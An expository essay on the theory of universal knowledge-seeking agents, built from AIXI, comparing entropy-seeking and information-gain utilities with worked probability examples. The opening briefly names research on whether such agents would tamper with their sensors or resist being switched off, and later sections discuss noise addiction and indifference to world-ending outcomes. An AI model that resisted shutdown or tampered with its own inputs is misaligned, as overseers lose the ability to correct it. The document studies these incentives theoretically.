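# The incentives of universal knowledge-seeking agents

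## Universal agents and the replacement of reward by information

A knowledge-seeking agent is a mathematical model of a planner whose only goal is to gain information about its environment. Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, gave the model its first full treatment in 2011. He started from AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter had introduced in 2000 as a theory of how a machine with unlimited computing power could learn to collect reward in any computable environment. Orseau kept nearly all of AIXI but replaced reward with information as the agent's goal.

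The result is a planner whose only motive is curiosity. Orseau, Mark Ring, Tor Lattimore, Hutter and others have studied whether such a planner would watch television static forever, tamper with its own sensors, resist being switched off, or walk into a place it could never leave. Some of the answers may matter outside the theory, because engineers give neural networks cruder versions of the same goal, usually as a bonus for reaching novel or surprising states.

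### The agent and its environment

The setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. At each discrete time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns a percept, which is everything the agent receives at that step. For AIXI, a percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and whose observations come from cameras and other sensors. A human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far.

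A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An environment takes a history and the agent's latest action and returns a probability for each possible percept.

Most practical work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest percept reveals everything relevant about the state of the world, and that the agent can always find its way back to where it was. The universal theory drops both assumptions. Its agents need the whole history, and they may fall into traps, which they cannot leave and where their later actions make no difference. The theory still assumes that the agent's reasoning takes place outside the environment, which can affect it only through percepts. Leike calls this the dualistic model and points out that it is often false, since real machines run on hardware that is part of the world.

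### Programs as hypotheses

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it needs a list of candidates. Hutter's list contains every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each candidate starts with a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment on some fixed universal machine (a computer that can run any other computer's programs). An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long starts at 1/1,024, which is the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. One whose shortest program is twenty bits long starts at about one in a million.

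Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the prior to two philosophers. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that fits the facts, and Ockham preferred the simplest. The prior keeps every hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight.

To predict the next percept, the agent averages over its candidates. Write $\nu$ for a candidate environment, $w_\nu$ for the probability the agent currently gives it, $h$ for the history, $a$ for the action and $e$ for a percept. The average, which the literature calls the mixture and writes $\xi$, is

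$$\xi(e \mid h,a)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e \mid h,a).$$

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the ratio of that candidate's prediction to the mixture's:

$$w_\nu \;\leftarrow\; w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h,a)}{\xi(e \mid h,a)}.$$

The new weights are the posterior.

Suppose an agent has a lever, a lamp and only two candidate environments. Pulling the lever always lights the lamp in environment A, but lights it only half the time, at random, in environment B. Let A have a two-bit program and B a three-bit program. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/8, or 2/3 and 1/3 after rescaling to sum to one. The probability that the lamp lights when the agent pulls the lever is then 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 under the mixture.

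The agent pulls, and the lamp lights. A's weight rises from 2/3 to (2/3 × 1) ÷ (5/6) = 4/5, and B's falls to 1/5. If the lamp had stayed dark, A's weight would have fallen to 0 and B's would have risen to 1. Leike points out that a single wrong percept permanently eliminates a deterministic environment, whereas an unlikely percept only lowers the weight of a random one.

### AIXI in one line

A planner that knew the true environment would have the well-defined task of choosing the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter obtains AIXI by replacing the true environment with the mixture.

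From there on, planning is arithmetic, though an enormous amount of it. The agent considers every action open to it now, every percept that might follow, every action it could take after that percept, and so on up to a horizon $m$, the last step whose reward it counts. Working back from the ends of these branches, it averages over percepts, which it does not control, and takes the maximum over actions, which it does. With two actions and two percepts per step, a plan twenty steps deep already has about a trillion branches. The whole agent fits into one formula:

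$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$. The last sum runs over every program that turns the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ into the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$, giving shorter programs more weight. Because those percepts include the ones the agent has already received, a program that contradicts the history contributes nothing, and the formula needs no separate step for Bayesian updating. The bracket adds up the rewards from now to the horizon. The alternating maxima and sums represent the agent's planning.

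The programs in this formula are deterministic and environment B above was not, but this makes no difference to the agent. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) treats the sum over programs as equivalent to a $2^{-K}$ prior over stochastic environments. It also replaces the fixed horizon with a discount, which gives later rewards less weight. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, less than a tenth of the total weight lies more than 22 steps ahead, so the agent in effect plans about that far.

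AIXI is incomputable, and more severely so than its inventor, Marcus Hutter, first thought. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that a program could guess the right action, revise its guess finitely many times and end on the correct one. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved this wrong, but showed that a version of AIXI whose actions are within a small margin of the best is limit-computable.

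Hutter says AIXI is worth studying because it serves as a gold standard for practical programs, much as exhaustive search of the game tree does for chess programs. He reports that one of its rough approximations learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still uses the theory, restating AIXI and its known failures as part of a framework for multi-agent learning.

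I think questions about incentives give a better reason to study universal agents than the approximations do. If an agent with unlimited computation behaves badly, the cause must lie in its goal, its prior or the setting, since more computing power would not help. Good behaviour in the ideal agent is weaker evidence about real systems, because it may depend on abilities they lack.

### Why Orseau gave up reward

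Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, had two complaints about AIXI. One is that some "teacher" has to provide its rewards and, in doing so, defines the task. Orseau concluded that AIXI is not a fully autonomous agent. In the journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, Orseau (2014) added that a model with this dependence is arguably an incomplete definition of general intelligence.

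How much this argument matters depends on whether the definition of intelligence should include autonomy, and many people would say it should not. A knowledge-seeking agent still depends on its designer to choose the universal machine, the horizon and the measure of information, but no one has to keep scoring its behaviour afterwards.

The other complaint is that AIXI can stop exploring too early. Hutter had conjectured that in the long run AIXI would match the average performance over time of an agent that knew the true environment. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that it can fall short, and extended the proof to agents with infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

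This surprised people, because Bayesian planning was supposed to settle the trade-off between exploration (trying things out) and exploitation (collecting reward from what one already knows). An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how it fails. An agent has two buttons. Up gives a reward of 1/2 every time and Down gives nothing, so any agent that does well must eventually stop pressing Down many times in a row. A second environment is identical, except that after a certain time a long enough run of Down makes every further Down give a reward of 1. An agent that has already stopped making long runs will never discover this. It will keep collecting 1/2, while a more persistent agent could expect at least 3/4, even after counting the reward lost during the run.

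AIXI can get stuck in this way even when its calculations are correct. Each test of Down sacrifices reward. Once the posterior makes a hidden payoff unlikely enough, the sacrifice exceeds the expected gain, and the agent stops testing. From then on it receives no percepts that could change that estimate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, describes AIXI as learning the value of the actions it takes but not, in general, of other actions.

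A passive predictor can recover from a bad prior because the data arrive whatever it believes. An agent chooses its data, so a bad prior can keep it from seeing the evidence that would refute that prior. Leike and Hutter show that no universal prior makes an agent explore enough to prevent this. AIXI is still Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike later showed that every policy has this property over the class of all computable environments, so it gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

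AIXI shares some of these limitations with every other agent. Lattimore and Hutter use the two-button example to prove that, when the discount is computable, no agent can converge to the best achievable value in every deterministic computable environment. For the usual geometric discount, they do construct an agent that meets a weaker standard, which requires only the average over time to converge. This agent resembles AIXI with an added exploration component, and it is also incomputable.

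That construction affects how far Orseau's proof supports his proposal. Under-exploration is not by itself a reason to abolish reward, since one can add exploration to a reward-seeking agent, as several people have done. The argument for dropping reward must rest on the point about the teacher, or on an interest in how an agent driven only by curiosity would behave.

### Changing only the utility function

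Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of these agents, describes the change as a move from reward to utility. Let $u$ be any function that assigns a number to a history. The values of $u$ at each step up to the horizon replace the rewards in the AIXI formula. The agent is still AIXI if $u$ returns the reward, and it is a knowledge-seeking agent if $u$ measures information. The prior, mixture, updating and planning stay the same.

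A reward-seeker has to weigh whether a test is worth the reward it forgoes, while a knowledge-seeker forgoes nothing it values except other information. In an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau said that "exploration is exploitation". The agent still has to plan, because it may have to pass up a little information now to reach more later, but it no longer faces the conflict that kept AIXI from pressing the Up button. Orseau's 2011 paper supports this with a proof that the new agent converges to optimal behaviour, by its own measure of value, for a class of horizons. Orseau says in the interview that this agent works only in deterministic environments.

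All of this needs a measure of information, and two standard quantities do most of the work. Entropy measures how uncertain a probability distribution $p$ is:

$$H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has zero. In the lever example, the agent's beliefs about its environment start at 2/3 and 1/3, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. After the lamp lights, the beliefs become 4/5 and 1/5, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits.

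Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same and positive otherwise. If $p$ is the posterior and $q$ the prior, it measures how far a percept has moved the agent's beliefs. The lit lamp moves them by only 0.06 bits, since the agent mostly expected it, whereas a dark lamp would have moved them by 1.58 bits. The divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. If the prior and posterior were swapped in the dark case, it would be infinite, because the posterior gives zero probability to an environment that had positive probability under the prior.

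Suppose the lamp stayed dark. The agent then knows that it is in environment B, but the percept from the next pull of the lever still has one bit of entropy. An entropy-seeking agent still has a reason to pull, because its utility is higher when its mixture assigned the percepts a lower probability. An information-seeking agent has no reason to pull, because its utility is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in, and that uncertainty is already zero.

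## Agents that seek observations they did not predict

The first knowledge-seekers were entropy-seeking agents, like the one that still has a reason to pull the lever after it has identified its environment. Orseau gave them two alternative utility functions in 2011. Write $\xi(h)$ for the probability that the mixture gives to the percepts in a history $h$, given the agent's actions. The Square-KSA's utility is minus this probability, and the Shannon-KSA's is minus its logarithm:

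$$u_{\text{Square}}(h)=-\xi(h),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(h)=-\log_2\xi(h).$$

If the mixture assigned a history a probability of 1/8, that history is worth −1/8 to the Square-KSA and 3 bits to the Shannon-KSA. At a probability of 1/16, the values rise to −1/16 and 4 bits.

### Surprise as a way of ruling out environments

Seeking surprise is a sensible way to seek knowledge if every candidate environment is deterministic. Such a candidate predicts a single percept after each action, so a history $h$ either fits it or refutes it, and $\xi(h)$ is the total prior weight of the candidates that still fit. An agent that minimizes $\xi(h)$ therefore rules out as much prior weight as it can.

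Suppose eight equally likely candidates are left and the agent can try one of three switches, each of which turns a lamp red or green. All eight candidates predict green for the first switch, so trying it would rule out none of them. For the second switch, seven predict green and one predicts red, so trying it would leave seven candidates with probability 7/8 and one with probability 1/8, an average of 6.25. For the third switch, four predict green and four predict red, so either colour would leave four. The entropy of the lamp's colour is 0 bits for the first switch, 0.54 for the second and 1 for the third. Both agents try the third switch, which has the highest entropy and leaves the fewest candidates on average.

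The agents' names come from what they maximise on average. Aslanides applies the two utilities to one percept at a time and takes the expectation under the mixture:

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{Square}}]=-\sum_e\xi(e)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\xi[u_{\text{Shannon}}]=-\sum_e\xi(e)\log_2\xi(e).$$

The first is minus a sum of squares, and the second is the Shannon entropy. In a deterministic world, the sum of squares equals the share of the remaining weight that the agent expects to survive the next percept. For the second switch, this share is 0.78, or 6.25 out of 8. The entropy is the number of times the agent expects to halve the remaining weight.

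These two goals can conflict. Suppose an agent has 32 equally likely candidate environments and a choice of two experiments. The first splits the candidates into four groups of eight, each predicting a different percept. In the second, sixteen candidates predict the same percept and each of the other sixteen predicts a unique one, so half the time the agent would learn exactly which environment it is in. The Square-KSA chooses the even split because it leaves 8 candidates on average, while the uneven split leaves 8.5. The Shannon-KSA chooses the uneven split because its entropy is 3 bits, compared with 2 bits for the even split.

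The Square-KSA and the Shannon-KSA disagree because they value rare percepts differently. As Aslanides points out, their utilities are nearly the same, apart from a constant, for percepts with a probability above one half. They diverge as the probability approaches zero. The Square-KSA gains almost nothing when a one-in-a-million percept replaces a one-in-a-thousand percept, because its utility can never rise above zero. The Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper bound, and the same change doubles it from about 10 bits to about 20.

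This makes the Shannon-KSA awkward to build. Aslanides and colleagues plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates a plan's value by simulating many possible futures. The search requires a known range for the utility, so they had to pick an arbitrary upper limit for the Shannon-KSA. An ideal planner with a finite set of percepts avoids this problem because it multiplies each surprise by its probability, so a one-in-a-million percept adds only about 0.00002 bits to the expected total.

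### Why the surprises run out

Orseau's main result is that these agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic environments. The gap between the value the agent achieves and the best value any policy could achieve from the same history shrinks to zero over time. Value here means the agent's own utility, so the theorem concerns surprise, not reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state that the result covers all deterministic computable environments.

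This result is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can do the same for reward when the discount is computable, although the two seem to conflict at first. The reasoning behind this result explains why they are compatible. It is easiest to follow for an agent that has a finite set of percepts and discounts the future by a fixed factor at each step.

The true environment always fits the history, so no percept ever eliminates it. The mixture probability of the history can therefore never fall below the true environment's prior weight, which is $2^{-K}$ if its shortest program is $K$ bits long. It follows that

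$$-\log_2\xi(h)\;\le\;K$$

for every history the agent could possibly experience there. An environment with a twenty-bit program can supply at most twenty bits of surprise, however long the agent lives. The agent may get them in a few large shocks or in thousands of small ones, but each percept on which the surviving candidates disagree removes some of their weight, and there is only so much to remove. In the end almost everything the agent sees is what it predicted.

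This would also be true of an agent that only looked at a wall, so the rest of the argument has to show that no available course of action would still surprise the agent. Suppose that, again and again, some other course of action would lead to a percept that surprised the agent by at least a fixed amount. The mixture then gives that percept a probability clearly below one, but at least $2^{-K}$ because the true environment predicts it. The agent is therefore uncertain what would happen, and the other course has at least some fixed amount of expected entropy.

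The agent's present course offers less and less expected entropy, so the agent must eventually switch to a course that offers more. A course with that much expected entropy has no nearly certain outcome, so whatever happens will remove at least a fixed share of the remaining weight. This can happen only finitely many times before the agent reaches the limit of $K$ bits, so the opportunities cannot recur forever.

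AIXI gives up on the Down button because the Up button never stops giving reward. But a knowledge-seeking agent's familiar options lose value as it learns them, so even a small chance of a surprise elsewhere eventually outweighs their remaining value.

Orseau's theorem holds for a class of horizon functions, which set how much weight an agent of a given age puts on each future step. Orseau kept this restriction in the 2014 journal version. Some restriction is necessary. For example, an agent might face a sealed box that it can open only once, and that yields slightly more information for every step it waits. An agent that always counts the next ten steps equally will plan to open the box on the tenth. One step later it will make the same plan again, so it will never open the box. With a fixed discount factor, the gain from waiting eventually becomes smaller than the loss from delay, and the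 agent opens the box. Leike also notes that an undiscounted infinite horizon may give a plan an infinite entropy-seeking value. The agent then cannot rank plans by their totals.

The theorem implies that the surprise still available within the agent's effective horizon goes to zero, but the agent can still have more than one candidate left. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. There is always another such hypothesis with a later date, and no observation made today can refute it. The comparison also covers only what remains possible from the agent's present history, so it ignores any opportunity that the agent has already destroyed.

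### Noise that looks like knowledge

The argument depends on the candidates being deterministic. The mixture can assign a percept a probability of one half either because two equally likely candidates predict opposite outcomes with certainty, or because every candidate assigns the percept a probability of one half. Observing the percept shows which candidate is right in the first case, but provides no evidence about the candidates in the second. Both utilities depend only on the mixture's probability, so they have the same value in both cases.

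Suppose an agent is in one of two equally likely environments, C and D, and has two actions. It can look at a screen, which shows one of 256 symbols uniformly at random in both environments, or run a test, which returns 1 with probability 0.9 in C and 0.1 in D, and otherwise returns 0. Only the test can help the agent find out which environment it is in.

Under the mixture, each symbol on the screen has a probability of 1/256, which makes the entropy of a look 8 bits. The test returns 1 with probability

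$$\tfrac12\times0.9+\tfrac12\times0.1=0.5,$$

so its entropy is 1 bit. The Shannon-KSA compares 8 with 1 and looks at the screen. The Square-KSA compares −1/256, or about −0.004, with −0.5 and does the same.

C and D gave the symbol the same probability, so by Bayes' rule both agents still give each a weight of one half after the look, and the next look is again worth 8 bits. Planning further ahead does not change their choice, because running the test would not lead to observations more surprising than those on the screen. Both agents therefore look at the screen forever and never run the test.

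No other policy would give the agents more entropy, so they are doing well by their own standard. The fault is in their utility function, which was meant to measure knowledge but does not do so in this world. More computing power or a better prior over C and D would not change the agents' choice, because a look offers 8 bits whatever the weights of C and D, and the test can never offer more than 1.

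The limit on total surprise fails here too. For a random environment $\mu$, the mixture probability of a history $h$ is at least $2^{-K}\mu(h)$, where $\mu(h)$ is the probability of $h$ in that environment. This lower bound is fixed in a deterministic environment, where $\mu(h)$ stays at one, but with the screen it falls by a factor of 256 at every look. The Shannon-KSA therefore gets 80 bits of surprise from ten looks and 8,000 from a thousand, even if the environment has a very short program.

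A screen that only appears random would not keep the ideal agent watching in this way. Suppose that a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program whose output looks random, produces the symbols, and that the program for the entire environment is 400 bits long. The agent can then get at most 400 bits of surprise from the screen, which is fifty looks at 8 bits each. Once the screen stops surprising it, the agent has to find surprises elsewhere or go without. This limit assumes that the agent has unlimited computation. For a machine that could not work out the generator, the symbols would be as unpredictable as random ones.

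Noise much weaker than the screen's can also stop an investigation. If a fair coin replaces the screen, each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as the first run of the test. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by running the test. Whatever the result, the agent is now 90 per cent sure of one environment, and its mixture assigns a probability of 0.82 to getting the same result again. A second test therefore has an entropy of only 0.68 bits, while a coin toss still has 1. The agent tosses the coin forever and never resolves its remaining 10 per cent of doubt.

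A noise source that picks uniformly from every percept the agent can receive has the highest possible entropy. No experiment could then be more attractive to an entropy-seeking agent, even one that would reveal the true environment in a single step.

Orseau acknowledged in his interview with Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent may take noise for information and become addicted to it, and that "it may stare at a detuned TV screen forever". He added that one could well regard this as a form of self-delusion. Aslanides and colleagues later saw both agents stay at a source of noise in a small simulated world. The agent in Orseau et al.'s *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* avoids the problem by seeking information gain, under which noise does not count as information.

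In the interview, Orseau also tentatively expected the new agent to behave better in deterministic environments, where it would not stay with one source of information for too long. This is hard to reconcile with Leike's later observation that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking values coincide when all the candidates are deterministic. If they do, the Shannon-KSA and its successor should agree on the value of every plan in such a class, provided they have the same prior and horizon. Any improvement would have to come from a different horizon, or be relative to the Square-KSA rather than the Shannon-KSA.

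### Mistaking the end of the world for knowledge

Entropy-seeking can go wrong even when every percept is predictable, if the environment may stop producing percepts. The universal prior allows for this because some programs in its mixture produce a few percepts and then nothing more. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept therefore add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the probability that no percept will come. Normalising the mixture rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

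Leike and Hutter show what can happen without this step. In their example, an agent is in one of two equally likely environments and cares only about the next percept, which is 0 or 1. It can take action $\alpha$ or $\beta$. After $\alpha$, the world ends with probability 0.9. If it continues, the percept is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so the agent learns which one it is in. After $\beta$, the world ends with probability 0.5. If it continues, the percept is 0 in both environments, and the agent learns nothing about which one it is in.

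The unnormalised mixture gives each percept a probability of 0.05 after $\alpha$. After $\beta$ it gives percept 0 a probability of 0.5 and percept 1 a probability of zero. Putting these numbers into the entropy formula yields

$$\alpha:\;-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.432,\qquad \beta:\;-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5.$$

The agent chooses $\beta$. It knows that any percept that follows will be 0, but percept 0 has a probability of only one half, so the formula gives half a bit of entropy.

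Trying to repair the sum by counting the end of the world as a third percept makes the choice worse, because $\alpha$ then scores 0.57 bits and $\beta$ scores 1 bit. Whether the world ends after $\beta$ is a fair coin toss in both environments, so it is noise, like the static on a screen.

Normalising corrects the preference. The two percepts after $\alpha$ now have probability one half each, which gives 1 bit, and percept 0 after $\beta$ has probability one, which gives 0 bits. Leike and Hutter note that a normalised universal prior predicts just as well and remains limit-computable. They also prove that, with a finite horizon, limit-computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the best entropy-seeking policy, as is also the case for AIXI.

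As a side effect, rescaling removes the chance of the world ending from the agent's calculation, so the normalised agent chooses $\alpha$ even though $\alpha$ has a 90% chance of ending the world and $\beta$ has a 50% chance.

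## Agents that seek information gain

An entropy-seeking agent cannot distinguish a noisy screen from an informative test, because its utility depends only on the mixture's predictions. Orseau et al. (2013) defined the information-seeking agent, or KL-KSA, whose utility also depends on what each candidate environment predicts. An observation that leaves this agent's posterior unchanged has no utility for it, however improbable the observation was.

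Orseau explained the motive in a talk that year. The abstract appears in Auer, Hutter and Orseau's *Dagstuhl Seminar 13321 Reinforcement Learning* (2013). AIXI does not explore its whole environment, so Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter looked for a Bayesian agent that does so optimally. Their definition works with any countable set of candidate environments, including stochastic ones, and any prior. They were most interested in the set of all computable stochastic environments with a universal prior.

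### Valuing a change of belief

Consider an agent that looks only one step ahead. For each percept that might follow an action, it works out the posterior it would then hold and measures how far this lies from its present one. The value of the action is the average of these distances, weighted by the mixture's probabilities:

$$V(a)=\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(w(\cdot\mid h,a,e)\,\|\,w(\cdot\mid h)\big).$$

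Here $w(\cdot\mid h)$ is the agent's present posterior, and $w(\cdot\mid h,a,e)$ is the one it would hold after percept $e$.

In the lever example, the lamp lights with probability 5/6, which moves the agent's beliefs by 0.063 bits. It stays dark with probability 1/6, which moves them by 1.585 bits. A pull is therefore worth

$$\tfrac56\times0.063+\tfrac16\times1.585\approx0.317\text{ bits}.$$

Most of this value comes from the outcome the agent considers unlikely.

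Leike and Hutter write the value in terms of the candidates' predictions. By Bayes' rule, a percept multiplies a candidate's weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so this ratio can replace the ratio of new weight to old inside the divergence. Leaving out the history and action, and setting normalisation aside, this gives

$$V=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

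For each candidate, the agent calculates how far the mixture's prediction would be from the truth if that candidate were true. An action is valuable if the candidates make different predictions about its result. The same formula applies to a longer plan, with $e$ standing for the whole sequence of percepts up to the horizon.

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, long before the agent was defined. He proposed judging an experiment by the information it is expected to provide, measured as the average fall in entropy from prior to posterior. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several goals that an agent can pursue without external reward, credits knowledge-seeking agents to Storck and others (1995) as well as to Orseau et al. The paper writes the KL-KSA's value as the mutual information between future sensor values and the parameters of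 the environment, which is the amount by which learning one is expected to reduce uncertainty about the other.

Planning for information gain over many steps also predates the KL-KSA. In *Planning to Be Surprised*, Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011) derived a method for choosing actions to learn about an unknown environment, and the method is optimal for a broad class of environments. Orseau et al. added the scope of the universal theory, in which the candidates include every computable stochastic environment.

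### Subtracting the noise

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the value splits into two parts:

$$V=-\sum_e\Big(\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e)\Big)\log_2\xi(e)\;+\;\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\nu(e).$$

The inner sum in the first part is the mixture $\xi(e)$ itself, which makes that part the mixture's entropy. The second part is minus the average entropy of the candidates' own predictions. Hence

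$$V=H(\xi)-\sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu).$$

$H(\xi)$ is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see, and the Shannon-KSA maximises this term alone. The average of $H(\nu)$ is the uncertainty that would remain if someone told the agent which environment it was in. Subtracting this average from $H(\xi)$ leaves only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the environment.

In environments C and D, the agent can look at a screen of random symbols, toss a fair coin or run a test. In each environment, the more likely of the test's two results has probability 0.9, so the test's entropy there is 0.469 bits.

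| Action | Entropy of the mixture | Average entropy within environments | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the screen | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Run the test for the first time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Run it again after a result of 1 | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |

The KL-KSA runs the test. After a result of 1, it is 90 per cent sure of C and a second test is worth 0.211 bits, but the screen and the coin are still worth nothing. The Shannon-KSA, which values every look at 8 bits, would only ever look at the screen. If the second result is also 1, a third test is worth 0.03 bits. If the second result is 0, the two results cancel out and the value returns to 0.531. No finite run of tests makes the agent completely certain, so another test is always worth more to it than the screen.

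Expected gains add up over a plan. Two tests have an expected gain of 0.531 + 0.211 = 0.742 bits, because the second test's expected gain is the same whichever way the first turns out. The total cannot exceed 1 bit, the agent's initial uncertainty between C and D, however many tests it plans.

Leike defines information gain as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior, but the calculation above used the divergence between them. The two measures can differ greatly for a single percept. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure of C and the second test returns 0. It is now undecided between C and D, so its entropy has risen from 0.469 bits to 1, which is an information gain of −0.531 bits by Leike's definition. The divergence between the old and new beliefs is +0.737 bits. Averaged over both possible results, each measure gives 0.211 bits. An agent that maximises expected information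 gain therefore makes the same choices under either definition, as long as the entropies are finite. It will also run a test that might leave it less certain than before.

If every candidate is deterministic, each candidate's own prediction has zero entropy. The subtracted term is then zero, so each plan has the same value for the KL-KSA as for the Shannon-KSA.

This holds only if all the candidate environments are deterministic, not just the true one. In the lever example, environment A is deterministic and B is random. Even if A is the true environment, the Shannon-KSA values a pull at 0.650 bits and the KL-KSA at 0.317, because both still give B some probability. This suggests another reading of Orseau's remark to Muehlhauser that he expected the new agent to behave better in deterministic environments. The new agent also considers random candidates, so its choices can differ from the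 old agent's even when the true environment is deterministic.

The subtraction also handles the environments that may end. In that example, action $\alpha$ would distinguish between two candidates but had a 90 per cent chance of ending the world, while $\beta$ had a 50 per cent chance of ending it and the agent would learn nothing from it. If the value formula uses the unnormalised probabilities throughout, $\alpha$ is worth 0.1 bits, a one-in-ten chance of learning one bit, and $\beta$ is worth zero because both candidates give its percept the same probability. The KL-KSA therefore prefers $\alpha$ even without the normalisation that the Shannon-KSA needed.

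### When noise is still worth watching

Orseau et al. state that their agent does not consider noise to be information. This is exactly true of the screen in C and D, where both candidates agree on the probability of every symbol. But an agent that does not yet know how a noise source behaves can still learn from it.

If an agent considers every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 equally likely, the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit under the mixture. The average entropy of a toss whose bias is known is 0.721 bits, so the first toss is expected to give 0.279 bits of information about the bias. After a hundred tosses the agent knows the bias quite well, and another toss is expected to give only about 0.007 bits. The KL-KSA then has little to gain from tossing the coin again, but the Shannon-KSA still has reason to, because the entropy of the next toss may still be close to 1 bit.

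Suspecting a hidden pattern can keep the agent watching the screen for longer. Suppose it assigns a 10 per cent probability to the symbols coming from a generator with an unknown 400-bit seed, and 90 per cent to their being pure noise. The generator's first fifty symbols spell out the seed, at 8 bits each, and the seed determines all later symbols.

If the generator exists, a look reveals 8 bits of the seed. Each of the first fifty looks is therefore worth

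$$8-0.9\times8=0.8\text{ bits}.$$

This is more than the test's 0.531 bits, so an agent that plans one step ahead looks at the screen fifty times before it runs the test. After those fifty looks, the generator hypothesis predicts a single next symbol, and another look is worth only 0.45 bits, so the agent runs the test once. That lowers the value of a second test to 0.211 bits, so the agent returns to the screen for a fifty-first look. If the symbol is not the predicted one, it refutes the hypothesis and leaves the agent nothing more to learn from the screen.

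I think this example describes the KL-KSA's response to noise better than the plain screen does. A universal prior contains infinitely many hypotheses about hidden processes that could generate the static, so an agent with this prior would not dismiss the static immediately. It would keep watching until it expected to learn more from something else. How long this takes depends on the prior.

### What the agent is guaranteed to learn

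Leike and Hutter report two theorems from the 2013 paper. The first is that the KL-KSA is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the information value it achieves converges to the best achievable. They state this for the class of all deterministic computable environments, while Aslanides states it for general environments. The second is that the agent also learns to predict the results of actions it does not take.

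An informal argument gives reason to expect both properties in random environments too. Suppose the true environment is among the candidates, the prior has finite entropy, and the agent discounts the future by a fixed factor. The agent's expected information gain over its whole life cannot exceed its initial uncertainty. If the value of the best available plan exceeded some fixed positive amount infinitely often, the agent would keep following such plans, and its expected gains would eventually exceed that limit. So the value of the best plan must go to zero with probability one.

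This statement is about probability under the mixture, but it also holds under the true environment $\mu$. The mixture gives $\mu$ positive weight, so any event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under $\mu$.

The second property follows from the first. The value of any policy is a sum of terms $w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$, none of which is negative, so it is at least as large as the true environment's own term. Dividing by that environment's weight gives

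$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\frac{V}{w_\mu}.$$

With probability one, the weight $w_\mu$ does not go to zero. As the value of the best policy goes to zero, the gap between the mixture's prediction and the truth also goes to zero, for every policy the agent could still adopt. For example, if C is true and the first test has returned 1, the bound on the gap for the next test is 0.211 ÷ 0.9 = 0.235 bits, and the actual gap is 0.036 bits.

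AIXI lacks this second property. In the two-button example, an AIXI that has stopped making long runs of Down can remain wrong about them forever. The KL-KSA cannot, if its horizon is long enough to cover such a run, because the run has information value as long as the agent's candidates disagree about its outcome.

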